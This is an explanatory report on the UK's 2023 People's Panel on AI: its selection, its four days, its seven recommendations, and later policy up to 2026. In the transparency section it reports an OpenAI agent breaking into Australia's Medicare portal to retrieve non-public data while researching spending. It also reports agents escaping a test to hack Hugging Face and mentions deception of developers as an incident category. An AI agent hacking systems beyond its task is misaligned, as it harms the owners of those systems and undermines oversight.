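# The People's Panel on AI (2023): its findings and recommendations on governing AI

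## How the panel worked and presented its conclusions

For the People's Panel on AI, eleven members of the public spent four days in London, from 31 October to 3 November 2023, following that week's high-level debate about how to govern artificial intelligence. They listened to speakers, tried out a chatbot, and questioned scientists and officials. On the last afternoon they presented seven recommendations to an invited audience. The panel was a mini-public, a small group of people picked to reflect a population who learn about an issue, discuss it and report their conclusions. Connected by Data, a UK campaign to give the public a say over data and AI, organised the panel, and the firm Hopkins Van Mil ran its discussions.

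### The summit, the Fringe and the reason for a panel

The occasion for the panel was the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, AI companies and invited experts at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November. The summit dealt mainly with frontier AI, which the UK government defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day (Connected by Data, *Data Policy Digest*, 2023). On the first day, the countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks and cooperation. The AI Fringe, a separate programme of public events in London and across the UK, ran alongside the summit from 30 October to 3 November. It was meant to widen the debate beyond frontier AI.

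Places at the Bletchley summit were limited, so the UK Government consulted people beforehand. In its summary, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), it counted 24 events with people from business, the media, charities and research, and called the exercise a "truly inclusive public dialogue". Tim Davies, research and practice director at Connected by Data, disagreed. He wrote in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* that few if any of the official discussions were directly with members of the public. The government's list of partners mostly supports this, since they were learned societies, research institutes, a trade body, a network of company founders and a standards body. However, ministers also met community groups, and the government published an international opinion survey on AI safety before the summit.

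Davies got the idea for the panel from a podcast episode about citizens' juries and the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small group of voters studies a ballot measure and writes an assessment of it for everyone else. Davies then circulated a rough concept note proposing to do the same for the summit and the Fringe. According to Connected by Data's *Behind the scenes*, the reasoning was that AI would affect everyone, so industry, government and elite institutions should not be the only ones shaping the debate.

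Mozilla was the panel's anchor funder, with additional funding from the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research body, paid for an independent evaluation. In the same weeks, Connected by Data also took a public position by coordinating an open letter with the Trades Union Congress and the digital rights organisation ORG. The letter's more than 100 signatories called for communities, civil society and workers to have a voice (Connected by Data, *Data Policy Digest*, 16 November 2023).

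### Twelve places, eleven members

The Sortition Foundation chose the panel's members by sortition, a lottery that is usually balanced for traits such as age, sex and region. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (Davies, 2023) describes the process. The foundation sent details to a list of people who had already signed up as potential participants, and over 490 of them expressed an interest. It then drew a stratified random sample of 12 from this group.

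The organisers of a stratified lottery first set quotas, such as the number of women or people from rural areas, and then draw at random among the combinations of volunteers that fill them. Many different lotteries can satisfy the same quotas, and according to the Ash Center's *Mini-Public Selection* (2023), each spreads the chance of selection differently among the volunteers. With 12 places for 490 volunteers, the average chance was about one in 41. If, hypothetically, 330 of the volunteers had been women and 160 men, an even split of places would have given each man about twice each woman's chance of selection.

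The published selection criteria were gender, age, ethnicity, region, whether people lived in a rural or urban area, and familiarity with AI, which ranged from confident of explaining it to completely new to it. *Let's give people power over AI*, by Tennison and Davies, also lists the level of deprivation of the area where each person lived. The panel had an even gender split, ages from 22 to 70, and an ethnic mix broadly in line with the UK's. Its members included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners.

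Davies counted 12 people on the introductory call but thanked 11 by name at the end of the week, and later accounts also give 11. Presumably one person dropped out, though the bulletins contain no explanation. All the members came from England. The Kavli Centre (KCESP) wrote that they came from across the UK, but the organisers consistently said England in their bulletins. The panel roughly matched the ethnic make-up of the UK but included nobody from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.

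### Four days in London

The members first met on Zoom on 25 October for a two-hour introduction. Some had planned holidays with ChatGPT or used AI at work, and others had never knowingly used an AI tool. They raised healthcare (mostly as a source of good examples), social media, jobs, manipulated information and the danger of AI falling into the wrong hands.

On Tuesday 31 October, a half-day, the panel members discussed AI already in their lives, such as smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery, then went to the British Library for their first Fringe session. The speakers included Nick Clegg of Meta, Madhumita Murgia of the *Financial Times*, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt and the MP Chloe Smith. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation then joined the members for an hour of reflection.

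On Wednesday the members tried ChatGPT and found that it had no access to current information. When asked who was prime minister, it named Boris Johnson and noted that its information ended in January 2022. Rishi Sunak had by then been prime minister for a year. The members also visited the Hopes and Fears Lab, a Kavli Centre project where scientists and visitors have timed 15-minute conversations, one to one or in small groups, about AI in relation to health, work, creativity and truth. At a Fringe session on public voice, a panellist asked the speakers whether they should start with what is good for society and only then consider the technology. The panel took up the same idea that evening in break-out groups, which started from questions such as how people want to work, travel and learn.

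On Thursday the subject changed from AI itself to who should do what about it. The members heard a session on the future of work and then watched recordings of the summit's closing plenary from the day before, in which working groups reported their conclusions. Four expert witnesses met them for a dedicated discussion of the roles of government, industry, academia and civil society. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) identifies them as:

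- Katie Arthur, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology
- Martin Tisné, of Luminate Strategic Initiatives
- Jack Stilgoe, of Responsible AI UK
- Abigail Gilbert, of the Institute for the Future of Work

After another Fringe session, on safeguarding democracy, the members wrote a "postcard from the future" describing 2028 if AI had gone well. By then they had discussed AI for about six hours. On Friday morning they reviewed how well the Fringe and the summit had reflected public concerns, and drafted their recommendations.

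### From fear to qualified hope

Tennison and Davies wrote that the members mostly felt fear at the start and grew more hopeful as they learned what current systems could not do. Their main example is the ChatGPT session. A tool that cannot name the current prime minister looks less like a mind and more like something a person can use and criticise. The conversations about medicine had a similar effect. Davies reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (2023) that one panellist concluded medical AI cannot outdo an existing doctor where data is missing, because it learns from existing data.

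Not every member was wholly hopeful. On Wednesday evening one was still "on the fence", with different hopes and concerns from before. Another had decided to learn about AI because it was not going away, which is closer to resignation than enthusiasm. In the panel's chapter of the report *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, the facilitator says that "a number of participants" left with fewer fears and more confidence that they could challenge uses of AI that worked against them.

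All of this comes from the organisers and facilitators, and from remarks they selected. They give no before-and-after scores. Members' feelings may also have been more mixed at the start than "fear" suggests. When Davies asked on the Zoom call for one word on how each person felt about AI, the ten different answers included "frightened", "nervous" and "trepidation" but also "curious", "intrigued" and "potential". Some members do seem to have become less afraid, but it is unclear how many or by how much. Reassurance based on the limits of a 2023 chatbot is also somewhat fragile, since ChatGPT can now search the web for the name of the prime minister.

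### The presentation and the seven recommendations

The panel presented its conclusions at 13:30 on Friday 3 November at Friends House in Euston, London, with a further audience on Zoom. People from the trade association techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Google and other organisations responded. The seven recommendations, which Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, published the same day, are in brief:

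1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens, impartial experts and governments.
2. A UK system of AI governance with citizens at the heart of decisions.
3. Awareness raising about AI across society, on risks as well as opportunities.
4. A safe transition, with training, to working alongside AI.
5. A continuing national conversation on AI, with the panel kept in being.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
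7. Transparency from stakeholders at all times.

Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told the members that theirs was the most important of the week's AI events to attend. Walker thought some of their points were already part of the debate and picked out the need to involve people as the crucial one. In the remarks that Davies quoted, Walker did not commit techUK to any of the seven recommendations. Another attendee liked the recommendation on work because it was specific and included training and taxes.

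Davies closed by asking the room what had resonated, what the recommendations implied, which of them people could commit to championing, and how they could make public voice part of their own work. One concrete result was a half-hour slot for the panel near the start of techUK's Digital Ethics Summit on 6 December. The programme entry from techUK (2023) describes the panel as "an experiment in public engagement". Davies (2024), in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, conceded that the project had not secured the mainstream coverage it aimed for, although the open letter, which had about a hundred signatories, had featured widely in reporting on the summit.

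Hopkins Van Mil produced a summary findings report in mid-November. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, wrote that it covered the thinking behind the recommendations, the values that should underpin AI, the panel's expectations of each sector, and its red lines, meaning uses or effects of AI that the members said should not be allowed. The independent evaluation followed, then a two-page brief for the techUK conference. In February 2024 Connected by Data issued a briefing, *Involving the public in AI policymaking*, to argue for deliberative reviews, in which a mini-public follows an event or policy process and publishes its judgement of it. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024), the briefing recommends that organisers of future summits run such reviews in parallel, that sponsors fund them, and that decision-makers use them as a key input.

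*Perspectives from the AI Fringe* appeared the same month and included the panel's chapter alongside others from academia, civil society and industry. Connected by Data also edited the panel's chapter. Apart from the evaluation, the panel's views have reached the public almost entirely through the people who convened or ran it.

### What eleven people can show

The panel writes in its own chapter that "no one group can speak for the entire public" and that its members did not all agree on every point. If one person in ten in England holds a certain view, a random draw of eleven people will miss that view about 31 per cent of the time. The chance falls to about 1.5 per cent with 40 people, the size of a US assembly on AI whose results Brookings helped to launch, and to below 0.2 per cent with 60, the size of the panel that Belgium convened over three weekends in early 2024. Quotas help represent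 the traits they cover, but only crudely when a panel has only twelve seats.

The opt-in pool is probably the bigger problem, because adding seats would not fix it. The lottery chose among people who had joined a list of potential participants and then volunteered to spend four weekdays in London talking about AI. Such people are likely to have more free time and more faith in public consultation than their neighbours, and nothing in the published criteria corrects for either. This matters most for the second and fifth recommendations, which are for more public involvement, because volunteers for a public panel, brought together by a campaign for public voice, might be expected to ask for that.

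What the members heard also depended on the Fringe, whose programme supplied many of the speakers, and on the organisers, who picked among its sessions. Some supporters had several roles. Mozilla paid for the panel, provided a speaker on the first day and responded at the last event. Milltown Partners, which ran the Fringe, sat on the panel's advisory group. The members heard from Meta and from a government official, but none of Thursday's four witnesses came from an AI company, and the panel heard the summit's case for concentrating on frontier risks largely at second hand.

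The project went from design to delivery in six weeks, and Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, had worried that this was too fast to do deliberation justice. At an online discussion in March 2024, which Connected by Data wrote up, Hopkins said that the worry had proved unfounded, that the team had kept to all the principles of deliberation, and that the pace had helped build momentum and trust. Hopkins was, however, judging the firm's own work. The independent evaluator also praised the project as highly ambitious, but did so on the Thursday, before the panel had drafted any recommendations.

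The organisers argue that deliberation can "dig deeper than polling" (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI*) because it yields the considered views of people who have had time to learn. They never offered the panel as a measurement of opinion. At the March discussion, Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute argued more carefully that large surveys have their place, but that deliberation is most useful where policy involves nuance and trade-offs, which questionnaires handle badly. Reeve also cited research by the institute in which attitudes varied with the particular use of AI.

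The panel is decent evidence that people with little or no background in AI can, within a week, question experts and agree on proposals that experts find worth answering. It also offers reasons and priorities that pollsters might never think to ask about. Other evidence is needed to show how widely the public shares them. On regulation, the civil society chapter of the AI Fringe report cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and a YouGov poll from October 2023, in which the UK public overwhelmingly backed strong rules for AI. But support for strong rules doesn't establish support for a global governing body or citizens' roundtables, which the panel proposed as ways to get them.

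## Recommendations on who should govern AI

Three of the panel's seven recommendations, the first, second and fifth, are about who should make decisions on AI. The members were clearer that citizens should be included than about what those citizens could do.

### A global governing body

The panel's first recommendation calls for a global body of citizens, impartial experts and governments, with cooperation on regulation that includes the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Companies are not listed as members, although the panel's plan for the UK includes industry. The panel members may have meant "impartial" to exclude scientists who work for AI companies, but they did not define it. According to Davies, the members said when reviewing the week that they had wanted to hear more about the power technologists hold and who ought to have it.

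They also did not say what the body could do. "Governing" suggests a power to make rules, whereas "regulatory collaboration" suggests helping national regulators work together. During the week, the members had welcomed comparisons with nuclear and airline safety, but those two fields have quite different institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, while the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards that each country applies through its own law. An AI body with inspectors would need far more money and consent from governments than one that only set standards. The panel did not choose between these two models or say how to select a few citizens to represent the world's population.

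Connected by Data took up that last problem in mid-2024, with interviews and workshops on global citizens' assemblies. The Living Library, which published a summary of the resulting report, lists its five options:

- deliberative reviews of AI summits and scientific reports, which is roughly what the People's Panel did
- an independent global assembly on AI
- a series of dialogues spread across the globe
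- a "collective intelligence" process that relies on technology
- adding AI to the agenda of other deliberative exercises

As of December 2026, the closest equivalent to the global body the panel proposed is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July. It is a forum for discussion and cannot make rules. Its co-chairs invited written submissions and held consultations, and a coalition of charities and universities used the occasion to campaign for a "citizens' track". Davies explains in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* that the leaders of official forums would create "docking points", where they would hear and consider evidence from public deliberations around the world. Funders would pay for local assemblies and for linking them to the global forums. *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (University of Sheffield, 2026) describes the evidence behind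 the campaign, a case book of more than 80 participation projects on AI with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries.

The campaign asks for less than the panel did. Its docking points would give citizens' conclusions a hearing, whereas the panel wanted citizens to be members. The work is also at an early stage. In July 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI sent its suggestions for the next Global Dialogue, and in September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

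Connected by Data is the campaign's interim secretariat and Davies co-wrote its white paper, so some of the people who pursued the cause in London have also pursued it in Geneva. But the acknowledgements published by the University of Sheffield credit a global citizens' assembly on food systems and climate and a symposium on participatory AI, and do not mention the People's Panel. Nothing suggests that the panel's first recommendation led to the UN Dialogue.

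The UK government's own international plan has no role for citizens. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree with the other G20 members during its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong.
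- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Under this plan the public would hear about the risks but have no part in deciding what to do about them. Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". This is a serious reply to the panel, because voters can remove a government but not a citizen chosen by lottery. The G20 also only partly addresses the point about the Global South. It includes India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union, but most poorer countries have no seat of their own.

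### Citizens at the heart of UK decisions

The second recommendation is more detailed. Roundtables of scientists, researchers, ethicists, civil society, academia and industry would provide evidence, and government and citizens would "then work with roundtables on decisions". This could mean that government and citizens decide after hearing the experts' evidence, or that everyone, including industry, decides together. Either way, it is unclear whose view would prevail if the citizens and the minister disagreed.

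The panel also did not specify how many citizens would take part, how long they would serve or which decisions they would handle. Decisions about AI range from a hospital buying a diagnostic tool to a minister drafting a bill, and it is hard to imagine the same group of citizens taking part in both.

The panel's chapter in the AI Fringe report gives a weaker version, in which citizens would sit alongside experts and industry while government forms policy. They would have "meaningful opportunities for influence", which is less than a share in the decision. One member took the stronger view that government and AI experts "need to come to the middle, and the middle is us".

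The civil society chapter of the same report quotes the recommendation in support of public participation at every level, from national policy to decisions in workplaces, schools and hospitals. However, Connected by Data was one of the six organisations that contributed to that chapter, so this is weak evidence that the idea had spread.

Three years after the panel, the people designing UK institutions for AI have mostly given roles to ministers, Parliament and experts. Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the Prime Minister. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, innovation and academic institutions. This is fairly close to the panel's roundtables, except that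 it leaves out citizens.

### A continuing conversation and the comparison with juries

The panel's fifth recommendation is for a continuing national conversation on AI that includes keeping the People's Panel, so that public voices stay part of a fast-changing debate. The members did not say who would run or pay for the panel, how often it would meet, or whether anyone would have to respond to it. They claimed no formal power for it, but argued that the state already trusts citizens with life-changing decisions when they do jury service.

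The comparison with juries is a good reply to people who think AI is too technical for the public. Jurors with no training weigh forensic and medical evidence, and their mistakes can send an innocent person to prison.

The comparison with juries is a weaker argument for giving citizens a share in policy. A criminal jury decides whether the prosecution has proved a charge under existing law, which a judge explains to the jurors. Panellists would help to decide what the law should be. They would have to weigh costs and priorities rather than reach a verdict, and the result would apply to everyone. Courts also have safeguards that the panel lacked. They summon jurors at random and can punish those who fail to turn up, both sides call and challenge witnesses, and a convicted defendant can appeal. The panel's members were volunteers, and its organisers chose the witnesses.

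Juries also disband after the trial. The comparison with juries therefore supports choosing new citizens for each question more than it supports keeping the same eleven, who would gradually come to know far more about AI than the public they represent.

*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) cites the political philosopher Cristina Lafont, who argues that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." She calls mini-publics a "shortcut" because everyone who did not take part has to defer blindly to the few who did.

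Citizens' assemblies may be a better model for the panel than juries. An assembly in Ireland studied abortion before the country voted on it, and British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform drew up a proposal that then went to a referendum. In both cases the electorate made the decision, but the panel's recommendation does not include a public vote.

The closest thing to a continuation of the panel came in 2024, when Connected by Data ran a People's Advisory Panel of six members of the public for a year-long research programme. In *Public Voices in AI*, Connected by Data says this followed "our success with the People's Panel on AI". The organisers recruited people who had already taken part in public engagement on AI. Margaret, Sharif and Adam appear on both panels' lists of first names, so three of the original eleven members probably served on both.

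The six met regularly on Zoom from July 2024 to February 2025, mostly to advise researchers, for example on which uses of AI to ask about in a survey. In November 2024 they also gave officials from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology their views on early design ideas for the government's Digital Centre. The group's work is the clearest follow-up to the 2023 panel, although Connected by Data does not report what the officials did with the advice. The group was also temporary and served a research programme, so it fell well short of the national conversation the members had in mind.

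### Binding law with penalties

In their discussions, the panel's members called for regulation and law "with teeth", both global and national, with consequences for anyone who broke it. This was perhaps their most concrete demand on government, though it is not among the seven recommendations. They looked to the European Union, whose institutions agreed the AI Act five weeks after the panel ended, and asked why the UK was not developing stronger binding rules. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" one member asked. Their picture of a good 2028 also included laws against harmful online content, with serious consequences for breaking them.

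The chapter does not explain why this did not become a recommendation. The members may have considered it part of "governance", or some may have disagreed with it. They also did not say which companies the law should cover, who would enforce it, or whether the penalties should be fines, product bans or something harsher.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed much of the missing detail in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. In the accompanying announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee pointed out that UK regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block a release they think too dangerous. Companies' cooperation with the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body,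 is voluntary.

Under the committee's plan, the riskiest permitted systems would need approval in advance, and a single independent body would set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. The government would also hold a public consultation on exactly which uses to ban. Only this part of the plan comes close to the panel's ideas on participation, though anyone can reply to a consultation and ministers need not follow the replies.

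The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, even wanted a regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". The phrase is common, and neither the announcement nor the report's summary mentions the panel. The committee relied on over 70 written submissions and ten sessions with academics, campaigners, companies, regulators and the AI minister.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view two months later. It found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps, including no power to restrict or halt deployment and no duty to report incidents.

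The government has not agreed to a bill so far. The governing party's manifesto made a commitment on the safe development of frontier models, but a witness complained in evidence published by UK Parliament that the consultation on the promised bill had reportedly been delayed and that the bill's scope was likely to be very narrow. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

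Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports the government's latest position. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. There is no timetable for an AI bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill now going through Parliament includes tougher fines for essential services that neglect their security, but Burnham accepted that it does not fully deal with AI. The member's question about repercussions still applies to most of what AI developers do in the UK.

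### The organiser's own aims

These three recommendations would all give the public a say in governing AI. The panel's organiser campaigns for this, which raises the question of whether it influenced the panel's conclusions.

The worry has some basis. In November 2022, a year before the panel met, Connected by Data told a parliamentary inquiry that AI regulation must give affected people and communities a right to take part in developing and governing AI systems. It also asked for transparency and "meaningful penalties and redress mechanisms". The panel later supported all three. An organiser can shape a panel's conclusions without telling members what to say, just by deciding whom they meet.

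Connected by Data's evidence does not fully match the panel's recommendations. Connected by Data wanted existing regulators to oversee AI where possible, and its evidence does not include the global governing body or the employer-funded retraining that the panel suggested. The absence of a global body means little, though, because the inquiry was about governance in the UK.

*Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, from the University of Edinburgh, cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60 per cent of UK adults did not feel they had meaningful input into government decisions about AI. This suggests that the panel had identified a real concern. It does not show that those people want a citizens' roundtable, since many might be content with a government that listened better or regulated more. The institute is also not fully independent of the panel, since it paid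 for the panel's evaluation and later backed the Citizens' Track.

The same Edinburgh announcement describes a day-long event with 99 participants from government, the NHS, finance, academia, civic society and the wider public. One of their main recommendations was a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI and society. This goes further than the panel's request that it continue, and it came from an event with different organisers. However, most of the groups that the university lists were professional, and the event's designer, Oliver Escobar, holds a chair in public policy and democratic innovation, so the recommendation doesn't show what a random group of citizens would ask for on their own.

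Two parliamentary committees with no particular stake in citizens' panels have also called for binding law with enforcement, so the organiser's influence is a poor explanation for the panel's support for it. The strongest support for giving citizens a lasting role, however, comes from people who study, run or campaign for public participation. They know the subject best and may well be right, but they are not neutral. A panel convened by a body with no stake in the answer would be a better test.

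### Citizenwashing

Critics of citizens' panels also worry about governments that use them for show. Petit and Oleart call it "citizenwashing" when a public or private body creates the illusion of acting for a representative group of citizens, with no real possibility of taking their views seriously. They sat in on every session of the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds such as the metaverse, which had 150 members, and of the Belgian government's 2024 panel on AI. They concluded that both panels had served to build support for policies that already suited the big technology companies.

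They found that participants were steered at several points. The Commission asked its panel what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left little room to ask whether anyone should develop them at all. Participants' first questions to the experts went unanswered until the end of the opening weekend, when an improv comedy troupe gave joke answers alongside the real ones. Organisers also showed a promotional film by Renault without critical comment. In Belgium, the organisers thought that participants had been too critical of AI early on, so they changed the experts for the last session to "re-balance" this. Only one of the 23 recommendations on virtual worlds mentioned binding legislation.

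The change of experts is stronger evidence than the panel's agreement with existing policy, because the organisers were reacting to what the citizens thought. A panel that agrees with existing policy may simply have been persuaded by it, and Petit and Oleart accept that agreement is not a problem in itself. They also had no differently run panel for comparison, and in Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking groups.

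The charge of citizenwashing does not fit the People's Panel very well. The definition covers private bodies, so it is not a complete defence that no government commissioned the panel. But the panel had no government policy to endorse, and its members criticised the UK for not having stronger law. They also heard from the Institute for the Future of Work, whereas critical labour and digital rights groups were missing in Belgium. Any steering would have been towards the campaign's aims. Unlike citizenwashers, Connected by Data wanted the government to act on the panel's conclusions.

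Petit and Oleart argue that mini-publics achieve little unless they connect with parties, trade unions, civil society and wider public debate. This part of the criticism applies to the People's Panel, which had an audience from industry and civil society but no promise of a response from anyone in power.

The danger would be greater if the government accepted the fifth recommendation. A department that kept the panel going could choose its questions and witnesses, then cite it when announcing a policy that ministers had already decided on. The panel did not ask for any safeguard against this, such as having witnesses chosen independently or requiring ministers to reply in public. The Citizens' Track has a similar problem, because one of its listed supporters is Missions Publiques, the consultancy that organised both panels that Petit and Oleart criticise.

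## Recommendations on transparency, education, work and the purpose of AI

The panel's other four recommendations cover what companies should disclose, what people should know about AI, how work should change and what AI is for. The transparency recommendation includes an unusually concrete idea, and a 2026 breach of an Australian government website is a good test of it.

### A flight recorder for AI

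The seventh recommendation asks stakeholders to act with transparency at all times. As an example, the members suggested an AI version of an aircraft's black box, which records data on every flight. After an accident, investigators independent of the airline and manufacturer open the box to find out what happened. The AI version would keep a developer's intellectual property private in normal use and become available when something went wrong.

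The organisers published two versions of the idea. In the recommendation, as Davies reported it, the record can be "shared openly" after a failure. The panel's chapter in the AI Fringe report describes a "tamper-proof audit trail" that investigators and inquiries could see when it is in the public interest, which is a much smaller step than making the record public.

The panel did not explain how to make a record tamper-proof. A standard method comes close by giving each entry in a log a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changes an entry, the codes after it no longer match, and an outsider who holds a copy of the latest code can detect the change.

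The example is also narrower than the recommendation, since a sealed record reveals nothing until there is an accident. Some members wanted everyday openness. One asked for full disclosure of social media algorithms, and another said companies had to balance earning revenue with being honest with the public.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based mostly on documents tabled in parliament. The last two dates come from Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

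- **19 June:** The agent, which someone had asked to research medical spending, fails to get non-public data from another health agency. It then hacks into the Medicare portal and retrieves both public and non-public data.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally, after reviewing "billions" of past agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public.
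- **11 September:** Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirm that the vulnerability exists.
- **22 September:** OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing.
- **24 September:** The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public.

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency, including at least 29 days after its own staff had written up the incident. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information. But Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials were not confident until the briefing that they knew what the agent had been doing.

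A flight recorder would have helped with that by logging the agent's original instructions, every command it sent to the server, the files it read and the test file it created there, with the time of each. Officials could then have checked OpenAI's statement that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, instead of relying on it. After another incident, in which an agent moved through several computer systems, an expert told Scimex, a science news service, that a single output cannot show this kind of danger and that evaluators must look at the whole sequence of actions.

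However, OpenAI must already have had some records, or its review could not have found the breach. Australia had no right to see them and, for twelve weeks, no reason to ask. Unlike a plane crash, the breach went unnoticed in Canberra, so a flight recorder would have been little use without a duty to tell the victim. A recorder also would not have fixed the delays on the Australian side, where the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

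The panel did not say what the recorder should log. Commands to outside servers are an obvious choice, but investigators might also want users' conversations, the model's written reasoning or details of its training. A fuller log would help them, but it would also store a lot of personal data, which the members were anxious to protect.

The panel also did not settle who could open the record. In this case, the candidates include Services Australia, the Australian police and a regulator in the United States, where OpenAI is based. Publishing the log on 10 September would have revealed to attackers how to get into a server that nobody had yet repaired, so sharing it only with investigators looks better, at least until the server is repaired.

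The trigger may be the hardest part. "When things go wrong" could mean serious harm, but this breach did little harm. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive" and compared the portal's security to a fence that was not very high. He was worried because the agent had got past it without anyone asking it to. The incident would have met a trigger based on unauthorised access, but not one based on damage.

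### Reporting duties in December 2026

California has the clearest comparison in force, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

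- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
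- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The Medicare breach probably fits none of these. It injured nobody, and the published accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. California took a similar view of a more prominent case, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold.

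If the Medicare breach had qualified and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the company would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before its email. But the report would have gone to an office in California, and it would have been brief, because the law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. These reports are exempt from public records requests. California's reporting duty would provide early notice, which a flight recorder cannot, but little of the evidence.

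OpenAI, one of the companies the law covers, had opposed it but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on carrying out the law, concludes that the state still needs to make sure government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Other places have passed laws that go further or are considering them. From 1 January 2027, New York's law will require disclosure within 72 hours. Illinois has also enacted reporting rules, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The UK has no equivalent duty.

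Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, including one to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting them creates no new duty and sets no start date. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government published the recommendations but not the review's findings on what went wrong.

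Without a clear duty to disclose, companies largely decide for themselves what to reveal. In another case, OpenAI agents targeted a German wiki, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, which is a fair point and a good argument for the panel's recommendation.

### Awareness without promotion

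The third recommendation is to raise awareness of AI in the classroom, the home, the workplace and the community, covering its opportunities as well as risks such as addiction to social media. In their discussions, members also wanted people to understand how AI uses data and where organisations already use it. One member said children had to learn "to discern what is real" and asked where the money for teachers' time would come from. The recommendation does not identify a source of funding or who would reach adults at home, where there is no teacher or employer to do it.

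Davies distinguished an open conversation from a communications campaign. In its account of its consultations before the summit, the UK government expressed concern that public scepticism and fears were slowing the adoption of AI, and it seemed to Davies to suggest publicising the benefits as the solution. The panel's first day suggested otherwise, because people who learn more about particular technologies may come to trust some of them less. That would be a failure for a promotional campaign, but it is a perfectly good result for an open conversation.

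The industry chapter of the AI Fringe report is closer to the campaign. It recommends showcasing uses of AI that have improved public services, and argues that if people understand AI better, the government can rely less on "one-size-fits-all" regulation. The panel wanted both education and binding law. This seems right, since understanding how a social media feed works does not let a person change what the company designed it to do.

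Professionals need education too. In the academic chapter of the same report, law professor Marion Oswald argues that police officers must understand the data and science behind an AI tool to judge whether its output is relevant and whether they are meeting their legal duties. An officer who treats a probability as a fact can cause harm unintentionally.

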